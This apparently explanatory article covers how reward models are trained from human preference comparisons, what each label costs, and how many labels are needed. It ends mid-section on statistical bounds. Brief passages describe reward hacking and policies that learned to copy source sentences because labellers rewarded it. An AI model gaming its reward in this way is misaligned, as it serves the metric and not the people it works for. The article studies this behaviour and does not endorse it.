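# The cost of human preference labels for training reward models, and ways to need fewer of them

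## What is a reward model, and what does one human comparison teach it?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another AI system, such as a summary of an article, an answer to a question, or a second or two of movement by a simulated robot. Developers train it on human judgements, usually about which of two outputs for the same input is better. Each of these judgements is a preference label, or comparison. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train the other system, known as the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022, OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

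### Why people compare outputs

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. Someone has to supply the reward. For a simulated walking robot, researchers can write a formula by hand. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) give an example that adds up survival and forward movement and subtracts a penalty for effort. They warn that such formulas require expert work and that a careless one can lead to reward hacking, where the program scores well by doing something nobody wanted.

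There is no formula for a good summary. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) calls ROUGE a rough proxy and cites earlier criticism of how poorly it tracks human judgement. Nathan Lambert, who wrote a textbook on RLHF, sees the lack of a formula as the core problem that RLHF tries to solve. He argues in *Preference Data* that nobody can write down a clearly defined loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) for what people want from an answer, so training has to rely on human choices instead.

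Demonstrating a behaviour is harder than judging it, and sometimes impossible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but not necessarily perform it. One task was a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Steering the robot through a flip by hand would be very hard, but anyone can watch two clips, each a second or two long, and pick the one that looks more like a backflip. After 900 of these choices, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour, the robot could repeatedly backflip and land upright.

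### The three steps of RLHF

The version for language models has three steps. The clearest description of them is in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

The first step produced a starting model. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. In the second step, the contractors judged several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the reward model on those judgements. The reward model was itself a language model. The researchers took a copy of a starting model, removed its last layer, which chooses words, and had the network output a single number instead. That number, the scalar reward, represents the overall quality of the output.

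The third step needs no human labels at all. The policy begins as a copy of the starting model and answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. So the researchers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues give, the reward for output $y$ on input $x$ is

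$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to that output, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to produce a certain summary. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.23, and a summary with a score of 1.2 counts as 0.97.

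Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, when the policy might otherwise settle on one kind. It also keeps those outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, which is the only kind it scores fairly reliably. The second reason matters more here because it means the comparisons also limit how far anyone can safely train the policy.

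### From a choice to a score

People supply choices and the reward model puts out numbers, so something has to connect them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

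Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above the other. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training then looks for scores that make the observed choices probable. For each label the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the choice the person actually made:

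$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Take two summaries of the same post, with current scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 0.73. If the person does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picks the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Either way training nudges the preferred summary's score up and the other's down, and the strength of the nudge is the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice: 0.27 when the label agrees with the prediction and 0.73 when it does not. Surprising labels therefore move the model most, including those that are surprising because somebody clicked the wrong button. (Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.)

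Changing the network's weights for this pair of summaries also changes the scores of outputs that nobody has compared, because the same network produces every score. This makes a reward model useful, since it can score millions of outputs after training on a limited number of pairs. It also means that an error learned from one pair can affect the scores of other outputs.

### What a single label leaves open

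A choice between two outputs is a yes-or-no answer, so it carries at most one bit of information. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed from the premise that each comparison reveals at most one bit about the true ranking.

Nine outputs can be ordered in 362,880 ways. Identifying one order takes 18.5 bits of information, so even a judge who never made a mistake would need at least 19 yes-or-no choices to sort the outputs.

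Most labels provide less than one bit of information. If the model predicts a choice with probability 0.73, and that probability is accurate, the label provides about 0.84 bits on average. At 0.99, it provides 0.08. Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that labels may provide almost no useful information when people split evenly, even though an even split is the most informative case by this calculation. People may split evenly because two answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious flaw that takes effort to find and most of them did not look for it. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in score. The second case is more worrying because the flaws that hurried readers miss are often the ones developers most want to remove.

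The label also doesn't record why the judge preferred one output. Suppose the winning summary was more accurate, a little longer and friendlier in tone. The choice is equally consistent with a judge who cares about accuracy and one who likes long summaries. Only a pattern across many pairs can distinguish these explanations, and only if the pairs include accurate short summaries and inaccurate long ones. The winning output also isn't necessarily good. As Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong, in which case the label marks the less wrong one.

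Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same probability (0.73) and the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, concludes that developers should judge a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons, and should not treat its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

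The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that score differences add up, but real choices need not follow this rule. If people prefer A to B and B to C, each with probability 0.73, both score differences are 1. The difference between A and C is then 2, so the model must predict that people prefer A to C with probability 0.88. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between answers from two language models, and found cycles larger than chance would explain. Giving each language model a single score cannot reproduce these cycles. The Bradley–Terry model is a convenient approximation rather than a finding about how people value things.

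### Ratings and rankings

A rating on a seven-point scale can carry more information than a comparison, up to 2.8 bits per output, and it gives some idea of how good the output is. But people use scales inconsistently. One judge may give a 5 to an output that another would give a 7, and the same judge's standards may drift during an afternoon.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the trade-off between scoring and comparing in seven experiments with 100 online workers each. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups.

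| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines* | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
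| Relevance of search results* | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

*No correct answer exists for these two tasks, so "error" means disagreement between workers.

Comparing produced fewer errors on every task, though the gap is small for taglines, the task most like judging prose. It saved less time than it appears to, because workers who compared saw the items in pairs and so gave half as many answers if each item appeared once. Per answer, they were clearly faster only on spelling and distances. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons are the better choice when their noise is low enough to make up for the lost detail. They advise a small trial on items with known answers, which are hard to find for essays and chat replies.

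Ratings and pairwise choices may not measure the same thing. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for the same answers and found that they disagreed in 58% of 500 cases judged by humans. That figure includes cases where one format gave a tie and the other a winner, so outright reversals are rarer. Some of the disagreements followed a pattern in which people rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two side by side.

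The most obvious thing missing from a plain choice is how much better the chosen answer is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one model that removes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, and another that polishes the style on two prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on more prompts, so counting wins favours it. They prove that no training method that uses only such wins can always find the model people would most want. They therefore asked labellers how much money the better answer would be worth to them, and collected amounts for over 25,000 pairs. Labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer, which is a small increase if the amounts are meaningful. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices, but it had the advantage of being trained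 on the same quantity the test measured. The amounts were also hypothetical, since no labeller had to pay them.

Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone still trains on pairwise choices. Even when labellers mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they prefer one answer, developers commonly reduce the mark to a winner and a loser before training.

Rankings are the more popular way to get more information from each reading. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine outputs for one prompt. Ranking four outputs gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, but the pairs are not independent. Putting A above B and B above C already puts A above C, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine contain at most the 18.5 bits of information in the order itself. Misreading one output can also make up to eight of those pairs wrong.

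Because of this, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training pairs and predicted new ones worse) after a single pass through the data when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if each were a separate observation. They fixed it by processing all pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the averaging, a prompt with nine outputs would also weigh six times as much as a prompt with four, because it makes more pairs. So a dataset's count of comparisons can greatly overstate how much human judgement went into it.

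Preference labels are expensive because each one takes a person's time and provides at most one bit of information. The reward model trained on them has to combine accuracy, coverage, tone and every other requirement into a single score, but no label records which of these decided the person's choice.

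## What does a preference label cost, and where does the money go?

Most of the price of a comparison pays for the labeler's time. Judging two short clips takes seconds, so at $30 an hour each choice in the backflip experiment would have cost about 3 cents. Comparing two chatbot answers takes minutes, because the labeler has to read the question and both answers and perhaps look something up. Buyers usually pay several people to judge the same pair and discard some of the judgments. Recruiting, instructing and checking the labelers adds to the cost.

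### The price of one usable comparison

The labour cost can be written as

$$\text{cost per usable comparison} = \frac{t \times w \times n}{k}$$

where $t$ is the time one person spends on a pair, $w$ is hourly pay, $n$ is the number of people who judge each pair, and $k$ is the share of pairs that the buyer keeps after quality checks.

This example uses round numbers that don't come from any real project. If one person takes five minutes to compare a pair of responses, at $30 an hour, that judgment costs $2.50. Having three people judge each pair raises the cost to $7.50. If the buyer keeps 80% of the pairs, each kept pair costs about $9.40, because the buyer also pays for the discarded ones. At that price, 50,000 kept pairs cost about $470,000.

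The $30 is close to an ordinary wage for this work. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, reports that people who train AI models earn an average of $31 an hour. The figure comes from job-site data compiled by Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories.

Published text lengths give a rough check on the five-minute figure. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that the chip maker NVIDIA collected and released. The conversation before the answers averaged 2,638 characters, and each of the two answers averaged 1,695. An annotator therefore had about 1,000 English words to read per comparison, which takes about four minutes at 240 words a minute. Annotators also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and the instructions encouraged them to check facts online, so five minutes is probably too low for this dataset.

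The factors multiply, so the price climbs quickly when the answers are long and the judges are specialists:

| Case | Minutes per person | Hourly pay | People per pair | Pairs kept | Cost per usable comparison | Cost of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 5 | $30 | 3 | 80% | $9.40 | $470,000 |
| One reader, nothing discarded | 5 | $30 | 1 | 100% | $2.50 | $125,000 |
| Half the pairs discarded | 5 | $30 | 3 | 50% | $15 | $750,000 |
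| Long answers | 20 | $30 | 3 | 80% | $37.50 | $1.9 million |
| Doctors, short answers | 5 | $150 | 3 | 80% | $47 | $2.3 million |
| Doctors, long answers | 20 | $150 | 3 | 80% | $188 | $9.4 million |

Ranking several answers at once lowers the price per pair. Suppose a prompt takes one minute to read, each answer takes two, and labeling costs 50 cents a minute. Comparing two answers then takes five minutes and costs $2.50. Ranking nine takes 19 minutes and costs $9.50, but it gives 36 pairs, at 26 cents each. The price per bit of information is a fairer measure. The ranking gives at most 18.5 bits, so each bit costs at least 51 cents, compared with at least $2.50 for a single comparison. The real saving is smaller, because people have to reread some of the answers to sort all nine.

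### What specialists earn

By 2024, demand for qualified labelers was already raising costs. Fortune (2024) reported that AI companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data. William Falcon, who runs an AI development platform, called one result "a crazy use of legal hours".

The $150 in the table is within the range Mercor advertises. According to Dagens PS, its adverts offer doctors $110 to $250 an hour and lawyers $60 to $150. Adverts are weak evidence of actual pay because a company that needs applicants has a reason to quote its best rates, but individual accounts make the middle of the range believable. An Italian lawyer said his legal assignments started at about $80 an hour, and a doctor said his hourly rate matched his medical salary. A school social worker in Florida, interviewed in El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*,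 earns as much from 20 hours a week of AI training as from 40 hours in her regular job. Data labellers on LinkedIn, by contrast, have reported earning around €3 an hour.

Skill and pay don't always rise together, because vendors also recruit where wages are lower. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the judges of code needed work experience in software engineering. About 35% of them were in India or Egypt and only a quarter were in the United States, where most of the judges of general questions lived. Wang and colleagues report that Scale AI, the vendor for both groups, sets pay partly by skill and partly by regional living costs, but they give no hourly figure, so outsiders can't tell which factor affected pay more.

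An hourly rate is also a poor guide to a worker's income, because paid work can shrink or end suddenly. Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, describes a woman with a doctorate whose $55-an-hour Mercor contract ended after two weeks. A communications expert interviewed by Bianet, a Turkish news site, went from 20 paid hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. She spent much of the rest of the time unpaid, refreshing her screen in the hope of new tasks. In April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting like this.

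Her client had also cut the time allowed for each task, and withheld pay when people ran over. In the formula, going from five minutes to three lowers the price in the worked example from $9.40 to $5.60. But hurried readers miss more flaws, so the cheaper label may also be worse.

### Discarded work and checking

The worked case assumes that the buyer keeps 80% of the pairs, but a careful buyer may discard more, as NVIDIA's previous dataset shows. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored two answers to each of 10,681 prompts for helpfulness and four other qualities. The answer with the higher helpfulness score can serve as the preferred one. At least three people scored each sample, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, so each sample had 3.41 annotators on average.

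Scale AI then had people review every annotation at least twice, and it removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. For each sample, the researchers kept only the three judgements that agreed most closely, and they dropped about 10% of the samples because even those three were too far apart. In total, Scale AI and the researchers excluded about half of the annotations.

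These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. If each pair the team kept had three judgements, and the team discarded as many pairs as it kept, each kept pair required about six judgements. At $2.50 per judgement, that is $15. If each review takes two minutes at the same pay, two reviews add $2 to every judgement, nearly doubling its cost. The total is then about $27 per kept pair, or $290,000 for the dataset. The times and the wage are assumptions. The counts and the share discarded come from Wang and colleagues.

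The extra work improved agreement, which the researchers measured with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For helpfulness, it rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the instructions and removed unreliable work, and to 0.791 after the final filtering. Some of that rise is automatic, because deleting dissenting judgements raises agreement among the remaining ones even when the dissenters were right.

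Expensive labels can still be the better purchase. When Wang and colleagues trained the same language model on different datasets, the reward model trained on HelpSteer2 picked the better answer 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test. The one trained on an older Anthropic dataset, with more than 160,000 comparisons, scored 73.9%. Careful checking was only one of several differences between the datasets, since HelpSteer2 also contained answers from stronger models and separate scores for five qualities. HelpSteer3-Preference later dropped RewardBench, partly because features of the test's format could distort the results. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to choose a dataset by its price per label.

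### Instructions and training

Some costs barely depend on the number of labels. Somebody has to write the instructions and revise them when annotators run into cases they don't cover. For HelpSteer2, the researchers had to explain how to judge helpfulness when the prompt was unclear, and whether an answer's coherence depends on earlier parts of the conversation. If writing and revising the instructions takes $40,000 of staff time, that adds $8 to the cost of each comparison when there are 5,000 of them, and 80 cents when there are 50,000.

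This limits the savings from using fewer labels. In the worked case, 50,000 comparisons plus instructions cost about $510,000. A method that needs a tenth of the comparisons would still cost about $87,000, or 17% as much. The method may also need new software or expert time, which would reduce the saving further.

The cost of training annotators depends on how many there are. About 200 worked on *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA's first dataset in this series, which contains 37,120 rated responses. The annotators took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. If the course and test took three paid hours at $30 an hour, training cost $18,000, or about 50 cents per rated response.

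HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, who each supplied on average only about 19 to 32 of the judgements collected for the released pairs. Paying everyone for three hours of training would have cost $576,000, or $14 per comparison, which is more than the cost of all the reading in the worked case. A large and varied pool of judges is therefore expensive even if each person works quickly, unless the workers bear the cost themselves. Some do, and Dagens PS describes repeated complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests and interviews that lead to nothing.

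### Vendors and their contracts

Laboratories buy much of this work through vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which charge a fee on top of the workers' pay. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Bianet puts its annualized gross revenue at about $2 billion in June 2026, or $5.5 million a day. These figures, which are Mercor's own, suggest that contractors receive roughly 73 cents of each dollar clients spend, so a client spends about $1.37 for each dollar of pay.

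These figures describe different months of a fast-growing company, and press reports disagree about its earlier revenue. If the company pays out the $4 million only on working days, the contractors' share falls to about half. A 37% markup raises the price per comparison in the worked example from $9.40 to about $12.80, so 50,000 comparisons cost roughly $640,000.

Clients pay the markup partly for speed. An executive at the vendor Invisible told Fast Company Middle East that a client may ask the company to find 50 experts in computational biology overnight and deliver usable data within a week. He and other vendors argue that laboratories would find this hard to do themselves, but they have an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI has reportedly hired more than 100 former bankers directly.

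Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a rare account from the buyer's side. A typical contract runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and he describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The buyer and the vendor use the first weeks to settle what the labels should look like, so the buyer usually throws out more of the early deliveries than of the later ones. The aim is to see the labels improving the model by the fourth or fifth week.

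The $500,000 is close to the worked case but doesn't confirm it, because Lambert gives neither the number of comparisons nor the pay. His description suggests that expecting to keep 80% of the labels may be optimistic. A buyer who has to discard the first two of six equal deliveries pays 50% more per usable label, before any other filtering.

Vendors have a limited supply of good workers and tend to favour large or famous customers, sometimes giving them discounts on the first deliveries. Buyers have to book labelling for mathematics and code weeks ahead. According to Lambert, some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

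Poor preparation by the buyer can also waste money. Labels are most useful when they compare outputs from the model in training or a closely related one, so a team whose software isn't ready may pay for labels that are out of date by the time it uses them. An inexperienced team may also have to keep buying comparisons of outputs from a model it no longer trusts, because the contract is still running. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never contributes to a finished model.

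### What laboratories spend in all

No leading lab publishes its budget for preference labels. Standard vendor contracts often forbid buyers from releasing the data, and Lambert wrote in 2026 that no openly released model came with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Published counts allow cost estimates for some well-known models. InstructGPT's rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. At the reading times assumed above, with one person per prompt paid $30 an hour, they would have cost between $150,000 (if every prompt had four outputs) and $310,000 (if every prompt had nine). Meta disclosed using more than 1 million comparisons for Llama 2, as Wang and colleagues note in the HelpSteer2 paper. These would cost $2.5 million with one reader each and nothing discarded, or $9.4 million at the price in the worked example. For Llama 3, Meta gave only a combined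 figure of 10 million demonstrations and preference examples.

Press estimates of total spending are far higher. *Feeding the machine*, an article in circulation by December 2025, gives a rough figure from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion for the year, most of it from about five companies, but warns that there are "no good statistics". Lu (2026), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, gives a figure of roughly $1 billion a year for each major laboratory. Lu writes for a recruiting company's blog and credits the number to a 2025 investigation by Time magazine, so his post is not independent evidence for it. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because five companies that accounted for most of $10 billion would be spending closer to $2 billion each.

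Both estimates cover all human-made training data, and much of the work that contractors describe does not involve comparing answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows a writer who joined a Mercor project with several hundred other people. They invented questions that users might ask, wrote ideal answers, and listed in detail what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. The Florida social worker's team writes instructions for the model based on fictional cases, and a separate team checks the answers. Other experts write medical, legal or mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer.

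Nobody has published the share of human-data spending that goes to preference labels. At the worked prices, a million comparisons would use less than 1% of a $1 billion budget at $9.40 each, and less than a fifth of it if doctors judged pairs of long answers at $188 each. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on human data must therefore either be buying several times as many comparisons as Meta reported for Llama 2, at specialist prices, or be spending most of the money on other work. The contractors' accounts make the second more likely.

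## How many comparisons does a reward model need?

The number depends mostly on how much the reward model has to learn. In one experiment, 5,000 labels were enough to teach a language model to write cheerfully. OpenAI collected about 65,000 for summaries of online posts, and its reward models were still improving slowly as the dataset grew. Meta used more than 1 million comparisons for Llama 2, and these had to cover almost anything people might ask a chatbot.

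Label quality also affects how many comparisons are needed. Two careful people comparing the same summaries often disagree, so most labels carry much less than one bit of information about which summary is better.

### Small datasets and copied sentences

A few thousand judgements can give a better training signal than ROUGE. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had one summary written by a person and four by computer programs, and five online workers had rated each summary on a three-point scale. The average ratings give up to ten pairs per article, or up to 5,000 in all.

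On summaries held out of training, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. Versions of ROUGE had correlations between 0.26 and 0.29, even though ROUGE compares each summary with the human-written one. The researchers then trained the same summariser once with each reward and showed the results to three people. The version trained with the learned reward got the higher rating on 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version on 15%, but there were only 20 articles.

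Much of this came from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. When Böhm and colleagues replaced BERT with a simpler network and kept the same ratings, the correlation fell to 0.32. The number of labels needed therefore depends on the network as well as the task, and a network already trained on ordinary text needs fewer.

For this reason, style takes especially few comparisons to teach. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to choose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. In one task they chose the most positive continuation, and in the other the most vividly descriptive. People preferred text from a policy trained on 5,000 of these choices to text from the original model, GPT-2, at least 86% of the time. Training on 20,000 choices made almost no difference, as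 the policy trained on 5,000 still won 47% or 48% of the time against the one trained on 20,000. GPT-2 had probably learned to recognise cheerful prose from its original training text, so it only had to learn from the labels that people wanted cheerfulness.

Summaries were harder. With 60,000 labels, the policies became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, but learned to skip greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but labellers liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

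This happened partly because the researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying policies were accurate on 26 posts and 29 articles, while a model trained to imitate human summaries was accurate on only 8 and 19. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is also much faster than checking a paraphrase, so labellers could work quickly by relying on that check. The reward model learned to reward copying, and more labels from the same people would probably have reinforced this.

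The experiment did not show clearly how many labels are needed. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 15,000 in 79% of cases but lost to the one trained with 30,000 in 60% of cases. On news articles, the order was different. Results varied a lot between training runs, and repeating the runs with human labellers was expensive. The researchers thought that the quality of the labels was limiting the policies' performance.

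### The same task with closer supervision

The next year, many of the same people at OpenAI tried again with much closer supervision. Stiennon and colleagues selected about 123,000 Reddit posts whose writers had summarized them in 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). The narrow range limited the effect of length on people's choices.

Labellers first went through paid training, where they sometimes learned right away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. In the real work, they wrote down what they understood from each summary before they read the post. This made confusing summaries harder to overlook, because labellers couldn't use the post to fill in the gaps. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, and dismissed the labellers who performed worst.

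The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues report that the labelling took thousands of hours, which fits the five minutes per comparison assumed earlier. At that speed, labelling all the comparisons would take about 5,400 hours and cost about $160,000 at $30 an hour, not counting the researchers' time.

People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate those authors, won 43% of the time. The policies' summaries tended to be longer, and correcting for length lowers their win rate by about five percentage points.

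It's less clear that comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time. The larger model had learned to imitate whatever summaries Reddit users wrote. A fairer baseline would have been a model trained on good summaries that the same labellers wrote in the time they spent comparing, but the researchers considered this too expensive to try.

### What doubling the dataset buys

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8.

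Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons takes three doublings, so it adds about 3.3 points. At the $9.40 per comparison in the worked example, the extra 56,000 comparisons would cost about $530,000, or $160,000 per point. Doubling the dataset again to 128,000 would cost another $600,000 and, if the trend continued, add about one more point. A larger network needs more computing power but no new labels, so it may be the cheaper way to gain accuracy.

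### How much information is in a noisy label?

Even people who know the task well disagree about summaries. In one sample of summary pairs, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Given these margins of error, the gap doesn't show that the labellers were better judges. The summaries all came from one model, and the figures exclude ties.

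An agreement rate can give an estimate of how often each person is right. Suppose that one summary in each pair really is better, and that two people each find it with probability $p$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

The solution is $p = 0.84$. If either summary was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, one label then carries

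$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

about which it is. Noise therefore removes almost two-thirds of the one bit that a perfect label would carry.

Noise in the test labels also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If the test labels are right 84% of the time, a perfect reward model would agree with only 84% of them. A measured gain of 1.1 points would then mean a real gain of about 1.6, because some of the model's correct predictions count as mistakes.

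A buyer who can afford three judgements could ask three people about the same pair or ask one person about each of three pairs. Three people who are each right 84% of the time reach the right majority verdict 93% of the time. But the second and third opinions mostly repeat the first, so they add less information than labels on new pairs would:

| Agreement rate | Chance each person is right | Bits from one label | Bits from three people on one pair | Bits from one person on three pairs |
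|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| 85% | 92% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.78 |

The first and last rows roughly span the range that Stiennon and colleagues report, from their least proficient labellers on hard pairs to their most proficient on easy ones. In every row, labelling three separate pairs gives more information than having three people label the same pair, and the advantage grows as labellers become more reliable. The figures for three people assume that the buyer keeps the exact votes. Keeping only the majority verdict lowers the middle figure from 0.71 to 0.64 bits.

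The researchers made the same choice in practice and usually bought one label per pair, even though they knew that a majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. The simple model of independent errors predicts 78%, which is fairly close. They still drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool, because finding unreliable labellers requires some overlap. Several labels per pair also make sense for a test set, where a wrong label can distort the comparison between two models.

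The table also helps explain why discarding doubtful labels didn't help OpenAI. Even a label from a person in the first row provides 0.23 bits, which the buyer loses by deleting it. The reward model got worse when the researchers removed labels that people had marked with low confidence, and it didn't improve when they left out the workers with poorer agreement. NVIDIA, by contrast, excluded about half of its annotations for HelpSteer2. OpenAI had already trained its labellers closely and dismissed the weakest, so fewer of its remaining labels may have been worthless or misleading.

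### When disagreement isn't error

Some pairs may have no right answer, although this calculation assumes that they all do. Stiennon and colleagues picked out one difficult pair, which summarised what a woman with no mother in her life had written about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. One summary captured her general situation but claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't said. The other was accurate but left out most of her problem. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second. They may all have been careful and disagreed about how much accuracy matters compared with coverage.

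If 84% of people truly preferred one summary and 16% the other, two random people would agree only 73% of the time. Agreement rates therefore can't separate mistakes from differences in taste, and a majority vote would count the minority's taste as an error. There is some evidence that mistakes were common on this task, because agreement between the researchers rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed. A colleague can point out things a person missed, but colleagues may also talk each other into agreement.

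Discussion would settle less when people's values differ. Stiennon and colleagues argue that in such cases developers shouldn't treat researchers' labels as the standard. They want people from the groups the system affects to help define good behaviour.

Errors can also fail to be independent. If labellers share a shortcut, such as checking whether a sentence is copied, they agree more often without being right more often. In the earlier experiment, Ziegler and colleagues found that two labellers chose the same Reddit summary out of four 46% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller did so only 38% of the time. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. The labellers may have shared a standard of their own, though the gap between 46% and 38% is within what chance could produce. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 46% for researchers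 and labellers.)

Extra labels average out independent errors, but they don't remove a shared one. The reward model just learns it more precisely.

### What statistical theory predicts

Statisticians can say more about the number of comparisons in a simplified case. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. For a summary these might include accuracy, coverage and length, and the labels only have to reveal the weight of each. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, then after $n$ comparisons the error in the estimated weights is at most

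$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $C$ depends on how large the scores can be. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. With many features, doubling their number roughly doubles the comparisons needed for the same error.

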